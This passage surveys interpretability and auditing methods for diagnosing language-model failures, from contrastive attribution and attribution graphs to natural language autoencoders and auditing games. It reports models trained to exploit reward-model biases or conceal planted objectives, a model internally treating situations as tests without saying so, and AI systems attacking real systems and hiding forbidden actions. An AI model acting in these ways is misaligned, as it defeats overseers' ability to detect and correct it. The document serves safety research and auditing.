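Even when someone knows that an answer is wrong, it isn't obvious which of the 2,000 maps to open. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, begin with the first token at which the answer leaves the correct path. They look for another token that would have kept it on the path, and then ask why the model preferred the wrong one. The quantity they explain is the difference between the two logits,

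$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}} = h^\top (w_{\text{wrong}} - w_{\text{right}}),$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state just before the choice and each $w$ holds the output weights for one token. A version of LRP adapted to language models spreads $\Delta\ell$ over all the earlier tokens. A positive score means that a token pushed the model towards the wrong choice, and a negative score means that it pushed towards the right one.

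The subtraction removes whatever the two choices have in common. Suppose a word in the prompt adds 2.0 to the logit of a comma and 1.9 to the logit of "and". An ordinary map for the comma would highlight this word strongly, although it adds only 0.1 to the difference between the two logits.

In one example, the user asked for a Shakespearean-style travel itinerary without commas. The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been fine. The model's map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma. In a larger model, the same word had a clearly negative score.

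Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures on four standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average input, tokens | Failures | Usable token pairs | Explained by a map or graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% | 18 of 21 |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with software tools | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% | Most |
| MATH | Mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% | 5 of 16 |
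| EvalPlus | Programming | 169 | 270 | 19.6% | 24 of 34 |

A pair was usable if swapping in the right token rescued the answer and the wrong token's logit was higher by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two-thirds of the failures dropped out because the researchers found no token that would have rescued the answer. On EvalPlus, 43.3% dropped out because they couldn't identify the first wrong token. (The counts in the last column come from batches of cases that two annotators labelled to check their agreement, so they are approximate.)

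The method explained roughly 18% of failures on IFEval, 14% on EvalPlus and 13% on MATH, estimated by multiplying the last two columns. The researchers already knew about all of these failures and had the correct answers.

Mathematical errors were the hardest to explain. In one case, the model had correctly written that $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. No word in the prompt caused this error, and Tan and colleagues think explaining it may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

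Among the failures that could be explained, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens, such as "commas". In others it gave too much weight to irrelevant tokens, and some failures showed both patterns. Finding "too little weight" adds little information, because if the model chose the wrong token, whatever favoured the right one must have been too weak, almost by definition. The map does show whether the model ignored the instruction or the instruction was outweighed by something else, which an engineer might fix differently. It doesn't show which other instructions the model would ignore.

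The judgements also depended on the reader. Before discussing their criteria, the two annotators agreed on whether a case had an explanation 47% to 71% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and on which pattern it showed only 39% to 58% of the time. After the discussion, which an outside reader wouldn't have had, these figures were 88% and 83%, respectively, on a new batch of programming cases.

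When the heatmap was uninformative, Tan and colleagues built a graph of how the scores pass from layer to layer. In one example, the model was told to repeat a request word for word and then answer it with product names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request, but then wrote "First", the opening word of the user's next instruction, instead of the brackets. In the graph, the evidence for the brackets moved ahead at layer 16, but several later layers then added more evidence for "First". By the end, "First" was about 190 times as likely as the brackets. The graph shows in detail where the wrong token overtook the right one, but not why those later layers added more evidence for it.

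Tan and colleagues tested whether software could sort such graphs into types of failure, as SpRAy is meant to do with heatmaps. They used the 23 failures that the heatmaps hadn't explained. Grouping the graphs by how the evidence built up across the layers gave three clusters, one with only three members. Grouping them by where the evidence came from gave clusters that matched the first set no better than chance. Twenty-three cases are very few, but the researchers take the result as a sign that an automatic list of failure types would be hard to build.

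The method works well for checking whether a known problem has gone away for the right reason. Most of the smallest model's instruction-following errors disappeared in models three and seven times its size. In the larger models, the words of the instruction also pushed the prediction clearly towards the right token. This suggests the larger models had learned to use the instruction rather than just a habit that happened to give the right answer.

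The highlighted tokens also affected the model's output. In a test on 60 failures, masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from making the error.

All of these failures came from small models, with 0.6 billion parameters on three benchmarks and 4 billion on GAIA2. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning on every benchmark except GAIA2 because it makes the first error harder to locate. The leading models of 2026 are much larger and usually reason at length before answering. They might recover more often from a single wrong token, which would make more of their failures usable. But their remaining failures may build up over many steps, and Tan and colleagues leave that kind of error for future work.

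### Tracing a prompt through millions of features

The graphs above connect whole internal states, each of which mixes many kinds of information. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trace prompts in finer detail. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied their method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. It works like this:

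1. The researchers train a stand-in for the model's neurons, with 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time. The idea is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but these features have to reproduce what the neurons compute.
2. They run a prompt through the original model and copy its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. They also add "error nodes" to make up the difference wherever the stand-in gets something wrong.
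3. Software calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the chosen token, and drops the weak connections. The result is an attribution graph.
4. A person works out what the features respond to and groups similar ones together.
5. The researchers suppress or boost those groups in the original model, to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the output changed to "Sacramento". An attribution map over the prompt's words couldn't have revealed the step through Texas, because "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

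Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In a shorter account of the research, Anthropic says the work takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

At that rate, a survey is impractical. If a strategy appears in 1% of prompts, and the method works on a quarter of prompts and takes three hours each time, a 95% chance of finding the strategy would require about 1,200 prompts and 3,600 hours, nearly two years of full-time work.

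Some of the gaps are also systematic, so more prompts wouldn't fill them. The graphs take the attention patterns as given. For example, when the model correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it had copied the letter from beside the right answer, but not how it had identified that answer. In the graph for a disguised request for malware, error nodes obscured almost everything of interest. The graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt, even when the model's answer depends on that inactivity, just as the untagged radiograph's score depended on the missing tag.

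A description of how the features interact on every prompt would be much more useful for finding failures. The stand-in contains fixed connections between features, and the Anthropic team could make sense of some of them. In arithmetic, for example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5. But the team found most of these connections hard to understand, partly because they leave out the effects of attention. Many features were also very narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

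One experiment came closer to a finding about a whole model. The team studied a version of the model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The biases included adding a rhyme about the task after a poem and telling people to call the emergency services when the subject was law. The features for these biases were active in every user-assistant conversation, even when no bias applied. Suppressing them cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

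If a strategy leaves a trace in every conversation, a reader could find the trace on any prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for such permanently active features to audit a model's most ingrained characteristics. However, they knew what they were looking for, and the features explained only part of the model's behaviour. The model also had a bias towards putting chocolate in recipes, and most of the push towards "chocolate" didn't come through these features.

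If they used the method as a safety audit, they think they might "get lucky" and catch a problem, but that there is a very significant chance they would miss the computation that matters. Finding nothing wrong would make them only slightly more confident that the model was safe.

### Progress since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released software for making attribution graphs of open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a later version that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers from five organisations have also replicated and extended the method in a joint project, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce. These tools let more people make the graphs, but each graph still covers only one prompt.

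Newer techniques read out concepts directly, without building a graph. The Jacobian lens multiplies a model's activations at some layer by a fixed table of numbers to get the concepts represented there. The table is an average, over many pieces of text, of how small changes in the activations affect what comes later. In *Circuits Updates* in October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented a version that removes noisy examples from the average. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat this as an early result.

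Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are, in models of up to trillions of parameters. In an old image network, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of them did.

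If he is right, people could list a model's real components instead of the features that one training run of an autoencoder happened to find. This would remove a serious objection to auditing by components, though a trillion-parameter model has far too many neurons for a person to read. According to testingthewaters's summary of Goodfire's evidence, switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. But rare failures hardly affect an average, so the weak activations could still matter for them.

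### Can another model do the reading?

Researchers have started to give language models parts of the search for failure modes, because the models read faster than people and people find the reading tedious. Tan and colleagues had four language models look for the first wrong token in each failed answer. On three benchmarks, at least two of the four agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, and people approved 86% to 97% of those choices. People still read all the heatmaps and graphs.

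Models can also label components. Goodfire reports that automatic descriptions of neurons predict when the neurons fire, but descriptions of a partly random autoencoder passed the same kind of test.

A newer approach makes the reader part of the method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. The first copy, $V$, takes an activation $h$ from the original model and writes a description of it in ordinary English. The second copy, $R$, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training makes the distance between the two as small as possible:

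$$\text{loss} = d\big(h,\; R(V(h))\big).$$

A vague or irrelevant description makes the reconstruction worse, so $V$ learns to write informative ones. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to audit the model. They found cases in which its internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it hadn't written this, and they confirmed their findings with other methods. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, reports that the method found signs of this on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark.

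The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers can't check a description directly. Instead, they judge it by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. According to the commentary, descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer, so an auditor should confirm even a recurring theme by other means. Brief descriptions may also leave out small details. If a hospital's name in a patient's notes had only a slight effect on an activation, omitting it would hardly harm the reconstruction, even if that effect sometimes changed the model's advice.

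### Auditing models with planted flaws

Researchers use auditing games to test whether such tools help. They train a model to have a particular behaviour and conceal it, then ask an auditor, either a person or another AI model, to find it. They measure a tool's value by how much better the auditor does with it than without it. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of audit for hidden objectives in 2025, according to *Spilling the Beans* (2025).

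*AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 language models with planted behaviours, and an AI agent that investigates them using whichever tools the researchers provide. Some tools that did well on their own failed to help the agent. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the suspect model. Tools that look inside the suspect model were sometimes useful, but the agent did best with tools that use only that model's inputs and outputs.

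The best automated auditor made little use of explanations and tried many prompts instead, much as Bilodeau and colleagues would recommend. Like other sampling methods, this misses any behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase unless the agent writes that phrase. Internal tools did better on a different benchmark, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents able to read descriptions of a misaligned model's activations outperformed agents without them, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data.

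These results may not apply to failures that nobody planted. In *AuditBench*, how hard a model was to audit depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results in these games can vary with the training method and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. A planted behaviour also has a definite description that an auditor can get right, whereas a real model might have hundreds of small failures, and the auditor wouldn't know when to stop looking.

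*Spilling the Beans* instead trains the suspect model to report its own hidden objectives. This needs no access to the model's internal activity, but the training changes the model being audited. The method also seems better suited to finding hidden objectives than ordinary failures, such as giving too little weight to the word "commas", because those failures involve no objective for the model to report.

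False alarms matter as much as detection, but success on *AuditBench* doesn't show how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model, because all 56 models in the benchmark have something to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about false alarms. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis seemed to detect brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

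Méloux and colleagues point out that attribution methods, probes and sparse autoencoders can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An AI reader would probably see meaning in those explanations too. If it checked all 30 million features of Anthropic's stand-in model and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have 30,000 false alarms to investigate. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

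### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from its original goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

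A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this on its deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey also argues that the need has become more urgent. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has spent a lot of time investigating why.

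Neither monitoring nor investigation requires a complete list of failures. An investigator starts from something that has already gone wrong, and so knows which conversation to examine. A monitor can check every conversation instead of a sample, so its checks will include even a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. It still has to recognise that behaviour without raising so many false alarms that people stop looking at them.
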